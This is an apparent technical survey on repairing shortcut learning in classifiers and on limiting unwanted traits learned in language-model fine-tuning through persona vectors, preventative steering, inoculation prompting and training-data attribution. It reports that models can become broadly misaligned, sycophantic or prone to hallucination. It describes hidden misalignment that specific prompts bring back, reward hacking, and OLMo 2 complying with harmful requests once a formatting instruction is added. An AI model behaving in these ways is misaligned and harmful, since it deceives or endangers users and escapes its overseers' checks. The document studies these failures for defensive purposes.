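Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, worked out when the effect should occur, using a simple model in which each feature votes for a label. The core feature and each shortcut have a strength s. A repair "covers" a shortcut by editing the training images so that it appears equally often with both labels, which removes its vote. For images in which the core feature points to the correct label, the margin is

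M = s_core + Σ s (uncovered shortcuts that agree with the label) − Σ s (uncovered shortcuts that disagree)

The model classifies the image correctly if M is positive.

In one version of the analysis, a feature that matches the label with probability p has strength log(p/(1 − p)). If shape and background in the cow and camel collection were independent for each label, the shape rule, which matches the label 92% of the time, would have strength 2.44, and the background, which matches 95% of the time, would have strength 2.94. A cow on sand would then have a margin of 2.44 − 2.94 = −0.50, so the model would call it a camel. In another version, every feature that remains after the repair always matches the label in training, and its strength depends on the size of the signal it produces.

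Suppose a bird's shape has strength 1.0, the background 1.5 and a watermark 1.2. The table gives the margin for each combination.

| Shortcuts removed | Neither misleads | Background misleads | Watermark misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 0.7 | 1.3 | −1.7 |
| Watermark | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Background | 2.2 | 2.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Both | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

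Before any repair, the model correctly classifies a bird on a misleading background because the shape and watermark together outweigh the background (1.0 + 1.2 − 1.5 = 0.7). After the developer removes the watermark shortcut, the shape alone doesn't outweigh the background, and the margin falls from 0.7 to −0.5. The worst group's margin, however, rises from −1.7 to −0.5. Every margin becomes positive only if the developer removes both shortcuts.

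Alavi proved that the worst group's margin always rises when a repair covers another shortcut, so worst-group accuracy never falls in this model. The repair can make another group fail, exactly when that group's margin was positive but no larger than the strength of the removed shortcut. In the example, the margin is 0.7 and the strength is 1.2, so the group fails.

A developer who checked only accuracy after removing the watermark would see that the model now got one more group wrong and no additional group right. They might abandon the change, even though removing the watermark is half of a repair that works.

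A developer doesn't always have to find every shortcut, because the model classifies all groups correctly once the core feature is stronger than the remaining shortcuts combined. If the watermark's strength were 0.8 instead of 1.2, removing the background alone would leave a worst margin of 0.2. Removing the strongest shortcuts first is therefore the most efficient order.

### Experiments with two, four and eight shortcuts

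Alavi tested the rule on a version of Waterbirds with two shortcuts. The background matched the label in 95% of training images, and a semi-transparent watermark matched it in 90%. Because the images were assembled from separate parts, Alavi could swap either shortcut without changing the bird.

| Shortcut removed | Accuracy where only the other shortcut misleads | Accuracy where both mislead |
|---|---|---|
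| Background | 97.3% → 93.5% | 66.5% → 93.4% |
| Watermark | 91.9% → 86.2% | 66.5% → 85.8% |
| Both | | 66.5% → 98.2% |

Each partial repair lowered accuracy by a few points in one group and raised it by far more in the worst group. The effect was mild here because the network had learned a lot about birds from ImageNet and its core feature was strong.

A harder test used small pictures of cats and dogs with four shortcuts: a patch in the corner, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each matched the label 95% of the time. Networks trained from scratch scored 99.2% on ordinary test pictures and 0% when all four shortcuts pointed to the wrong label. Alavi trained networks with every subset of the shortcuts covered. Covering a shortcut that matched the label lowered accuracy by 32.7 points on average when another shortcut still pointed to the wrong one. Covering all four raised worst-group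 accuracy to 70.9%.

That repair also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures to about 73%, roughly what these networks could achieve from the animals alone. The drop came from pictures where the network misjudged the animal but had been getting the right answer from the shortcuts. One prediction also failed because of these pictures. Extending the repair to more shortcuts was not expected to change accuracy on groups whose misleading shortcuts it already covered, but their accuracy fell by 8.5 points.

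The largest test added four more shortcuts: a second patch, a dot, a stripe and a checkerboard texture. Alavi covered only the original four and looked at the 15 groups in which those four pointed to the correct label and at least one new shortcut pointed to a wrong one. Average accuracy in these groups fell by 42.4 points, from 89.7% to 47.3%. Eleven of the groups became significantly worse and none improved. In the other four, only one new shortcut pointed to a wrong label, and the other three could still outweigh it. Training a network to ignore the original shortcuts therefore did not teach it to ignore the new ones.

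Covering all eight brought average accuracy in these groups to 72.5%, still 17 percentage points below the unrepaired network. Some of the apparent damage from a partial repair is therefore accuracy that came from the shortcuts, which any complete repair would also lose.

### Does the remaining shortcut get stronger?

The UrbanCars results look as if the repaired networks came to rely more on the remaining shortcut, and Li and colleagues describe them that way. The margin rule offers another explanation. In its log-odds version, removing the watermark leaves the weight on the background unchanged, but the network misclassifies birds on misleading backgrounds because the watermark no longer offsets the background. A wider gap fits either explanation, so it does not show that reliance has increased.

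The eight-shortcut experiment suggests that real networks can also start using a shortcut they had mostly ignored. In one training run, the unrepaired network made no clear use of the grating or the checkerboard. But Alavi's search for shortcuts, which retrains the network after each round of repairs, found all eight within three rounds in every run. This is only suggestive, because the search may have picked up a weak effect that was there from the start. Measuring how strongly the network responds to each shortcut before and after a repair would settle the question, but comparing accuracy in groups cannot.

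The effects of shortcuts may also interact rather than simply add up. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a repair for several shortcuts in transformers, hypothesizes that a network may rely less on a strong shortcut when a weak one is also present, but leaves the interaction for further study.

### Why counting changed predictions misses shortcuts

A test that counts changed predictions, like the spurious score of Adebayo and colleagues, can miss shortcuts that carry the same information. Suppose the core feature has strength 1.0, two shortcuts have strength 0.8 each, and all three agree with the label in every available image, giving a margin of 2.6. Reversing one shortcut lowers the margin to 1.0, so the prediction stays the same and the test detects neither shortcut. Reversing both lowers it to −0.6, which makes the prediction wrong.

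With eight shortcuts, changing any one of them at random altered at most 1.3% of predictions. A search based on changed predictions found no shortcuts in three of five training runs, and Alavi would have left those networks unrepaired. A search based on the size of the change in the network's raw score found all eight in every run, and the resulting repair reached 71.2% worst-group accuracy. When other cues are present, a low spurious score is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores a particular cue. Changes in probability are a better measure, but they are also very small when a network is extremely confident.

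Raw scores need a suitable control, because almost any large edit changes them. Alavi first compared each edit with slight blurring or brightening. By that standard, 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as replacing one water background with another, also counted as shortcuts. When Alavi also compared each edit with a placebo of the same type, no placebo counted as a shortcut, and every shortcut found in the first round still did. Alavi chose this control after seeing the results, so a new study should check it.

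### Edits that alter the true label

Repairs based on edited images depend on each edit leaving the correct label unchanged. An image generator can change the correct label by redrawing the bird as well as its background. Alavi measured the effect of such label errors by pasting in a bird of the other class while keeping the original label.

On the two-shortcut version of Waterbirds, repairing only the background shortcut gave 93.4% worst-group accuracy. When 5% of the edited training images contained the wrong bird, accuracy fell to 63.4%, slightly below the unrepaired network's 66.5%. In those images the bird contradicts the label and the background is random, so usually only the watermark matches the label. Training on them teaches the network to rely on the watermark over the bird.

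The simple model gives a formula for how many bad edits a repair can tolerate. Let p be the probability that the core feature matches the label, and suppose one uncovered shortcut matches it with probability ρ. Bad edits make the core feature look less reliable, and the repair fails once it looks no more reliable than the shortcut. The limit on the share of bad edits is

δ* = (p − ρ)/(2p − 1)

If p is 0.9 and ρ is 0.8, the limit is 12.5%. If the repair covers every shortcut, ρ falls to 0.5 and the limit rises to 50%, so an incomplete repair needs edits with fewer errors than a complete one does.

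Real limits can be much lower. For the partly repaired bird classifier, Alavi predicted a limit of 10%, but accuracy collapsed well before that. Only about a fifth of the images showed waterbirds, and correcting for this lowered the predicted limit to 3%. That fits the results, but Alavi made the correction only after the first prediction had failed. The four-shortcut networks had no sharp limit. With all four shortcuts covered, worst-group accuracy declined gradually from 73.3% to 54.7% as the share of bad edits rose to 30%.

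Alavi's procedure inspects 50 edits of each type before training and rejects a type if its share of bad edits could plausibly exceed 15%. This caught the swapped birds every time. Skipping the inspection lowered worst-group accuracy from 98.2% to 85.6% with two shortcuts and from 71.3% to 60.8% with four. But finding no bad edits among 50 only shows, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below 5.8%. A repair that fails when 3% of edits are bad would require inspecting about 100 edits and finding no errors.

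### Exact edits and machine-generated edits

The best results above depend on exact edits, which are possible only because researchers assembled the images from parts. Alavi also tried a fully automatic version for ordinary photographs. This version compares images that the network gets wrong, or nearly wrong, with those it classifies most confidently. Language and vision models turn the differences into hypotheses about shortcuts, and an image generator makes the edits. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the automatic search with generated edits and with access to a library of exact ones.

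| Dataset | No repair | Generated edits | Exact edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds with two shortcuts | 66.5% | 78.9% | 98.0% |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 80.0% | 93.5% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 72.0% | 94.1% |
| Hair colour (celebrity faces) | 44.8% | 42.8% | not available |

The generated edits rarely damaged the object, at most 0.3% of the time on the first three datasets. Their main problem was that they often failed to change the shortcut. Of the edits that the checking model accepted, only 14% to 43% changed the type of background. None of the three image editors in a pilot test could reliably add or remove the watermark. For hair colour, where gender was the shortcut, an automatic inspection rejected nearly every proposed edit.

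Exact edits brought all three UrbanCars gaps to within about 2 points of zero. In the same experiments, JTT, a method that gives extra weight to images a briefly trained network gets wrong, reproduced the Whac-A-Mole effect. It narrowed the background gap from 8.3 to 1.2 points but widened the object gap from 10.1 to 16.4.

A possible example in text comes from Alavi, who trained classifiers on rewritten sentence pairs and tested them on pairs in which a large overlap in vocabulary is misleading. Training on one type of rewrite, which made the second sentence wordier, lowered accuracy from 59.0% to 56.6%. Adding more types raised it to 62.3%. Wordier rewrites were also the most likely to change the correct label, which may explain part of the initial drop. Training on all twelve types without any search for shortcuts worked at least as well, at 64.7%. When edits are easy to make and rarely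 change the correct label, covering many possible shortcuts may therefore be better than trying to identify the important ones.

### Consistency training and a planted shortcut

A developer can also use a form of consistency training that teaches a model to give the same answer whether or not a suspected cue is present. This needs few or no new labels, but it copies the model's existing behavior, including its mistakes. Alavi's repair for images included a consistency term, which made bad edits more harmful. With both bird shortcuts covered and 10% bad edits, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with the term and 96.9% without it.

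*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested seven types of consistency training on language models with planted faults. One fault was a shortcut in restaurant reviews. In the training data, reviews that mentioned "ambiance" tended to have ratings of 3 or 4, and the researchers reversed this pattern in the test data.

Five of the methods have the model generate its own training answers, for example by keeping the answer it is most confident in or by asking it to revise a draft. These methods had no consistent effect on how much the model relied on the shortcut. Reliance fell in about half of the 173 training runs and rose in the rest, and the average change for each method was below 4 percentage points.

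The other two methods use pairs of prompts, one with the misleading cue and one without. Bias-augmented consistency training teaches the model to give the same answer when the cue is present as it gave without it. This reduced errors from the shortcut by 13.2 points on average, and reliance on the shortcut fell in 14 of 20 runs. Activation consistency training instead makes the model's internal activations on the two prompts more alike. It increased errors by 9.5 points, and reliance fell in only 6 of 20 runs. Neither result is statistically significant, so the study does not show that either method weakens or strengthens such a shortcut.

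The same two methods clearly affected other faults, reducing reward hacking by about 50 points but increasing sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, by 10 to 19 points. Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy increased because their sycophantic models already gave sycophantic answers to the clean prompts. A similar problem could arise with shortcuts. If a model ignores "ambiance" on the clean prompt but relies on another misleading word, consistency training will preserve its reliance on that word. Consistency training can also affect behaviors it doesn't target. Scores for complying with harmful requests rose after training in 489 of 494 runs.

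Shortcuts may interact differently in language models. Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, suggest that a model's built-in preferences, such as favouring common label words, can help it pick up new shortcuts from examples in its prompt. Changing only the examples would leave those preferences in place.

### How to re-test a repaired model

After a repair, developers should report accuracy for every combination of agreeing and misleading shortcuts, not only the average or the accuracy for the repaired shortcut. A practical procedure is as follows:

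1. List every shortcut found so far, including those the repair did not target.
2. Build a test set for each combination of these shortcuts. Inspect the edited images to check that the label is still correct and that the shortcut really changed.
3. Compare the original and repaired models on every combination and on ordinary data. Repeat this over several training runs, because results can vary considerably between runs.
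4. Change each shortcut separately and measure how far the model's raw score moves, using a placebo edit of the same type as a control. This shows whether the model has come to rely more on a shortcut that the repair did not target.
5. Search the repaired model for new shortcuts, starting with its mistakes, and repeat the repair if the search finds any.
6. Test the model on data from a new source. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out, avoiding the known shortcuts does not prove that a model uses the core feature.

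Each added shortcut doubles the number of combinations, from four with two shortcuts to 256 with eight. The most important combinations are also the rarest in ordinary data. To find 100 natural images in which both UrbanCars shortcuts mislead, a developer would have to collect about 40,000, so edited images are usually necessary.

When there are too many combinations of edits to test directly, developers may be able to estimate their effects from those of single edits. In the four-shortcut experiment, Alavi measured how much each shortcut changed the score for each picture and added the changes together. These sums explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy across the other groups. Those shortcuts were independent and easy to edit separately, so developers should check some combinations directly before relying on such estimates.

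Results for each combination also help a developer decide whether to use an incomplete repair. On the two-shortcut version of Waterbirds, removing only the watermark shortcut raised accuracy by 19.3 points on images where both shortcuts misled and lowered it by 5.7 points on images where only the background did. Across just those two groups, the repair raises overall accuracy if deployment includes at least three images from the first group for every ten from the second.

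## Using trait vectors to screen fine-tuning data and limit what is learned

Developers often fine-tune a large language model, training it further on a smaller dataset, such as medical questions with answers. Repairs designed for classifiers are hard to apply to this data. A language model writes whole responses, so there is no single label by which to sort examples into groups. The unwanted feature is often a broad trait such as sycophancy, which nobody can crop out or mask. The datasets can also be too large to read. For example, the public dataset LMSYS-Chat-1M contains about a million chatbot conversations.

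Fine-tuning a model on one kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated topics too. This is called emergent misalignment. As in the example of the cows and camels, two rules fit the training data. The model can learn to write insecure code or to be an assistant that harms its users, and the difference shows only outside the training data.

### Extracting a persona vector

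Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) introduced an automated way to find a concept vector for a character trait, called a persona vector. The method needs only the trait's name and a description in ordinary language. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, describe the steps:

1. Write questions that could bring out the trait, and instructions that either encourage or discourage it.
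2. Have a language model answer the questions under both kinds of instruction. A second model discards answers that do not match their instructions.
3. Run the model under study on both sets of answers. At each layer, average its activations over all the words and word pieces in each set.
4. Subtract one average from the other, which gives one vector per layer: v = h̄(trait) − h̄(opposite).

Anthropic checked that the vectors affect behaviour by adding them to the activations of two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The "evil" vector made the models discuss unethical acts, the sycophancy vector made them flatter the user, and the hallucination vector made them invent facts.

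### Predicting what a dataset will teach

A persona vector can show how far a dataset would push a model towards a trait before anyone trains on it. For each prompt xᵢ, the developer compares the dataset's response yᵢ with the response yᵢ′ that the model would have written itself. The projection difference is the average gap between the two along the vector:

ΔP = (1/n) Σ [h(xᵢ, yᵢ) − h(xᵢ, yᵢ′)] · v/‖v‖

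Here h is the model's activation for a prompt and response. The method compares the dataset's response with the model's own response to the same prompt because a question about crime might activate the "evil" vector whatever the answer is. If the dataset's response scores 4 along the vector and the model's own scores 3, only the difference of 1 counts as something new to learn.

The Anthropic team built some datasets to induce evil, sycophancy or hallucination, and others that contained ordinary mistakes. The projection difference predicted well which traits a model would show after fine-tuning. Changes in traits also correlated strongly with how far fine-tuning had moved the model's activations along the matching vectors.

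Models trained on one dataset containing wrong answers to school mathematics problems became more evil and sycophantic and hallucinated more, even on questions unrelated to mathematics. A developer who read the dataset would find arithmetic errors and might expect the model to get worse only at arithmetic. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) builds on this result and argues that training a model against its own beliefs can induce misalignment.

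### Flagging individual examples

The same calculation can rank individual examples. The Anthropic team ranked conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and fine-tuned models on high-scoring, low-scoring or randomly chosen ones. Models trained on high-scoring conversations showed more of the trait than those trained on random ones, and models trained on low-scoring conversations usually showed less.

An alternative is to have a language model read each example and remove those that show the trait. When the team applied such a filter first and repeated the comparison, the pattern remained. Some examples the filter missed also looked harmless to people. Requests for romantic or sexual roleplay activated the sycophancy vector, and answers to vague questions promoted hallucination. For vague questions, a developer could replace the answer with a request for clarification instead of deleting the example.

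This shows that the vectors find something the filter misses, but not that they can replace the filter. The experiment compared large groups of examples, so a high score does not prove that any one example is harmful. Scoring also takes a lot of compute, because the model has to write its own response to every prompt. As with TCAV, someone has to name the trait in advance. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports higher accuracy from combining such vectors with estimates of each example's influence on training.

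### Preventative steering

If a developer can't remove the flawed examples, they can try to stop the model from learning the trait. Preventative steering does this by adding the persona vector to the activations during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards:

h̃ = h + εv

where ε sets the strength. Anthropic compares this to a vaccine. Suppose a model's activations are at 1 along the "evil" vector, and the training responses are easiest to predict at 5. Ordinary training changes the weights until the activations approach 5. If the developer adds 4 during training, the activations are already at 5 and the weights don't need to move in that direction. Once the developer removes the 4, the model is back at 1.

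Subtracting the vector during training should therefore strengthen the trait, because the weights learn to compensate for the subtraction. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that this raised broad misalignment from about 24% to 51%, while a random vector of the same length lowered it. The experiment used one training run per condition.

Another option, concept ablation fine-tuning, projects the direction out during training, much as projective ClArC does, so that the model can't use it. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) notes that this reduced misalignment from training on insecure code roughly tenfold in one coding model.

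A developer can also subtract the vector after training, whenever the model is used. The Anthropic team found that this reversed the trait but lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while preventative steering caused little or no loss.

### New facts and harmless data

Learning new facts can make a model hallucinate more. A true fact that is new to the model resembles an invented one, so training on such facts can teach it to state things it is unsure of. In a follow-up experiment, members of the team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each rephrased as 20 short conversations. For each method, they chose the steering strength that returned hallucination to its original level.

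| Method | Strength | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | – | 93% |
| Fine-tuning, then subtracting the vector | 2.0 | 37% |
| Preventative steering | 1.25 | 79% |

Preventative steering kept far more of the new knowledge and left MMLU scores unchanged, but it still cost 14 percentage points.

The team also used preventative steering while fine-tuning on data that did not induce the traits, which included correct medical answers and answers the model had written itself. Evil scores stayed near zero, sycophancy and hallucination scores fell from their starting levels to about zero, and MMLU scores barely changed. Developers may therefore be able to use the method without first proving that a dataset is flawed. However, neither the trait scores nor MMLU tests whether a model with almost no sycophancy still agrees with users who are right.

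### Side effects on refusals

MMLU also doesn't measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested refusal in three models, using harmful requests from a standard test called HarmBench. They fine-tuned each model on data that demonstrated hallucination or sycophancy, which raised the trait to between 89% and 100%, and then repeated the training with increasingly strong steering. The table gives the results at the highest steering strength.

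| Trait | Model | Trait score with steering | Harmful requests that succeed, no steering | Harmful requests that succeed, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
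| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |

The hallucination vector had a much larger effect on refusals than on hallucination. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have made the models less likely to refuse, and steering may mostly have prevented that. This side effect was desirable, but steering with the sycophancy vector made refusals more or less likely depending on the model and the test. On Qwen2.5-14B, compliance with the unsafe prompts in another test, XSTest, rose from 42% to 59%. MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 points as the steering strength increased, so they would not have revealed these changes in refusals. Each result comes from a single training run.

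Steering had only a weak effect on hallucination here, but it removed the whole increase in the new-facts experiment. Steering in that experiment covered every layer, whereas Tang and colleagues steered only one. Grant and colleagues also steered one layer and lowered hallucination only from 99.3 to 86.0 on a 100-point scale. Their data contained direct examples of hallucination, which may matter as much as the number of layers.

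### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting gets a similar result by adding an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted trait. The developer leaves the responses unchanged and drops the instruction when the model is in use. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Inoculation Prompting* with mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

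Their explanation is that the model can already produce Spanish on request, so the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising and reduces the pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" likewise greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three different datasets. For insecure code, a similarly worded instruction that did not mention the fault had no such effect.

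In a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried the method on the "ambiance" shortcut in restaurant reviews. Telling the model during training that reviews in the ambiance category have higher ratings recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. An unrelated instruction about shoe size worked much worse. The developer therefore has to know what the shortcut is, but doesn't have to label or edit any examples.

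Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing an instruction by measuring, before training, how strongly each candidate brings out the behaviour. In four of five cases, this measure correlated with how well the instruction worked, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90. Small changes in wording can still matter. In a test of sycophancy about mathematics, replacing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" with "Respond as if…" made the instruction much less effective. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* also finds that inoculated models rarely correct the user's mistake.

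Inoculation fails when the model can't or won't follow the instruction. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hate speech, which safety-trained models refuse to write even when asked. The researchers instead train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to produce the trait, attach it while the model learns the task, and then discard it. This suppressed the trait in all three of their hard cases, while preventative steering did well in two. Across nine experiments, however, the basic adapter preserved less of the wanted behaviour than either steering or inoculation prompts.

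### Different mechanisms

The blog post *Inoculation prompting* describes preventative steering as a variant of the technique that uses steering instead of words. Grant and colleagues tested whether the two methods work the same way by training Qwen2.5-7B on strongly "evil" responses. Before training, they measured the direction in which the first updates would push the activations. The first row of the table gives the cosine between that direction and the "evil" vector. A positive cosine means that training strengthens the trait.

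| Measure | No defence | Preventative steering | Inoculation prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push along the "evil" vector | 0.0122 | −0.0214 | 0.0023 |
| Loss on the training responses | 3.70 | 3.97 | 3.36 |
| "Evil" score after training (0–100) | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |
| Change in activations along the vector after training | +5.7 | −7.0 | +2.2 |

The two methods prevented the trait about equally well. Inoculation lowered the loss, as expected if the instruction makes the responses less surprising. Steering raised the loss and reversed the direction of the push. In the earlier example, this is like adding 6 instead of 4, so the activations start at 7 and training pushes them down towards 5. Once they reach 5, removing the vector leaves them at −1.

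The mathematics links the two measurements. As the steering strength changes, the loss changes at the rate

dL/dε = Σₜ ∇L(hₜ) · v

where the sum runs over all positions in the text. The loss is lowest where this sum is zero, which is also where the push changes direction. In the experiment, the minimum was at a strength of about 0.75. The main tests used 2, well past that point.

To test whether the push causes the trait, Grant and colleagues controlled the direction of the push during training without any steering. Forcing it away from "evil" lowered the trait score from 90.0 to 0.5. Forcing it towards "evil" while the model trained on normal data raised the score from 0 to 97.7, but made the model much less coherent. Removing the part of the push towards or away from "evil" weakened preventative steering, raising the score from 23.6 to 43.2, but made no difference to inoculation. Inoculation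 must therefore work mainly in some other way, and the reversed push explains only part of how steering works.

The difference matters for a model that already has the trait. When the researchers continued training an "evil" model on more evil data, steering lowered its score by 61 points compared with undefended training, while inoculation with a set of three prompts lowered it by 0.7. On a milder version of the model, steering lowered the score by 28.2 points and inoculation with a single fixed prompt lowered it by 4.8.

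Neither method is always better at prevention. On Llama-3.1-8B, inoculation reduced the "evil" score to 0.9, while steering left it at 55.8. Both methods can also block things the developer wants the model to learn. When the evil responses were also in capital letters, a model trained with neither method used capitals 99% of the time. Steering reduced this to 51%, and inoculation to 55%.

### What inoculation leaves behind

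An inoculated model may still have the trait and show it only under certain prompts. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, found misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no special instruction and 48.1% of the time when they restored the inoculation prompt. Such tests use the unmodified model as a comparison, because a prompt that asks for malice could make even that model give some malicious answers.

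Harmless prompts can also bring the trait back. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that led it to identify as Hitler, and inoculated it with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most inoculated models almost never claimed to be Hitler without the instruction, but nearly always did with it, compared with 31% for models without inoculation. Even the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often triggered the claim.

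Part of inoculation prompting's apparent success may come from using different prompts in training and testing. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* reports that irrelevant instructions, such as a fact about Venus, sometimes also suppressed traits, including wanted ones. Rephrasing the inoculation prompt in thousands of ways restored the wanted trait but usually brought back some of the unwanted one. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, attribute both problems to using the same prompt on every example.

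Activations can help find the prompts that risk bringing back misalignment after inoculation. Kwon and colleagues compared the model's activations just before it answered with its average activations on the inoculated training examples. For Qwen2.5-7B, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with how often a prompt brought back misalignment, compared with 0.67 for text similarity. *Sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting* (Gautam and Shah, 2026) reports that bias-augmented consistency training after inoculation makes misalignment less likely to return. The basic adapters of Riché and colleagues left no triggers for misalignment in three tests.

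### Repaired data and later retraining

Only screening can repair the data, because preventative steering and inoculation leave every flawed response in place. Deleting or rewriting the flagged examples also protects later models trained on the dataset. With the other two methods, a later model trained without the vector or the instruction may still learn the trait. A persona vector is specific to one model and has to be recomputed for the next. An inoculation prompt can stay in the dataset, but the developer should check that the new model follows it.

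Screening has to be thorough, because even a small amount of remaining bad data can do harm. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and harmless conversations. With 20% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on standard questions, but 22.3% of the time when asked to format its answers like code. Even with 5% insecure code, it still gave some misaligned answers in that format.

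Later training on good data reduces such a trait but may not remove it. After GPT-4o had been trained on insecure code alone, further training on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation brought its misalignment close to zero on standard questions and to 0.41% when prompts used the code format. A developer who tested only standard questions would have missed this small remainder. Developers should therefore repeat the tests after each round of retraining, with prompts that resemble the flawed data and any inoculation prompt they used.

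## Tracing a language model's unwanted behaviour to its training examples

Persona vectors let a developer screen data for a trait they have already thought of. But often a fault appears only after training, and the developer has to trace the behaviour back to the examples that caused it. This is called training data attribution.

### Harmful compliance in OLMo 2

OLMo 2 is a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Ai2 fine-tuned the 7B version on example conversations, then trained it with DPO on about 378,000 preference pairs. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) describes a fault that appeared during DPO. The model refused plain harmful requests both before and after DPO. When a harmful request included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit, the model refused it before DPO but often complied afterwards. For one such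 request, the share of harmful answers rose from 0% to 95%.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, measured the fault on 120 requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, with 100 answers to each. The larger 32B version of OLMo 2 had the fault to a greater degree. A word limit does not make a request less harmful, so the formatting instruction acted as a shortcut in the model's decision to comply.

Most tests of data attribution use examples that researchers planted, so they know which ones a good method should find. Nobody planted this fault, so the only way to check an attribution was to change the data and retrain. Ai2 (2026) points out that this kind of debugging requires the individual preference pairs, the intermediate versions of the model and the training recipe, all of which it publishes. Outside researchers can't debug most commercial models this way.

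### Matching the new behaviour to preference pairs

Goodfire represented both the change in behaviour and each preference pair as vectors in the activations of the pre-DPO model, then looked for pairs that pointed the same way:

1. Collect prompts that show the fault. A language model wrote 8,000 harmful requests, and the researchers attached formatting instructions to them. They kept the 150 requests that drew harmful answers only from the post-DPO model and only with the instruction attached.
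2. Run the new and old answers to each prompt through the pre-DPO model. Average the activations over each answer, subtract the old average from the new one, and average the result over all 150 prompts. This gives the behaviour vector, b = (1/150) Σ [h(x, new) − h(x, old)].
3. Do the same for every preference pair, subtracting the rejected response from the chosen one: dᵢ = h(xᵢ, chosen) − h(xᵢ, rejected).
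4. Rank the pairs by the cosine of the angle between dᵢ and b.

Since DPO trains the model to favour the chosen response, a pair with a high cosine should push the model towards the new behaviour, and one with a negative cosine should push it away.

To check the behaviour vector, the researchers added it to the activations of the pre-DPO model. The model then complied more often with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, but hardly more often with those without one. The vector had therefore captured the specific fault rather than a general willingness to comply. Unlike a persona vector, which starts from a description of a trait, the behaviour vector starts from answers that the two versions of the model gave.

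In the highest-ranked pairs, the chosen response complied with an explicit or demeaning request and the rejected response refused. These requests often included detailed instructions about tone and format, which may explain why the model learned to treat such instructions as a reason to comply. In the lowest-ranked pairs, the chosen response refused and the rejected response complied. The dataset therefore contained examples favouring each behaviour, and a ranking of individual pairs cannot explain why the model learned to comply.

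### Three repairs to the preference data

Goodfire changed the dataset in three ways and repeated DPO each time from the same starting point. The table compares the results with a model retrained on the original data.

| Change to the data | Fall in harmful answers | Effect on school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% | No noticeable change |
| Swap the chosen and rejected labels on those pairs | 78% | Small loss |
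| Remove all pairs involving four of the 20 source models | 84% | No significant change |

The third repair was possible because 20 language models had written the responses. The researchers calculated how often each model's chosen responses appeared among the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs, picked the four models with the highest rates, and removed every pair in which either response came from one of them. They did this with four rankings, and each ranking gave a different set of models. Removing pairs worked best when the ranking came from a variant of the probe that compared each pair with the 150 behaviour vectors separately and kept the highest cosine similarity.

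Dropping source models is an imprecise repair. If all 20 models had contributed equally, removing four would have deleted about 37% of the pairs, compared with 8% for the first repair. The larger fall in harmful answers therefore doesn't show that source models are a better guide to the fault than individual pairs. But this repair is easy to apply, and it can remove bad pairs that the ranking missed.

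Removing or swapping pairs also made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. This is the side effect a developer would most expect from training a model to refuse more, so this kind of repair needs testing on harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

### Costs and rival rankings

Goodfire compared its probe with two other ways of ranking the pairs. One used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to rate how toxic each response was, and ranked pairs by the difference in rating between the chosen and rejected responses. The other was LESS, a gradient-based method that estimates how training on each pair would change the model's parameters and compares that with the change that would produce the fault.

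Of the three methods, the probe gave the largest reduction when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, but the other two did better at the smallest removal size tested. A developer who can remove only a few examples might therefore prefer one of the other two, or have people read the top-ranked examples from all three.

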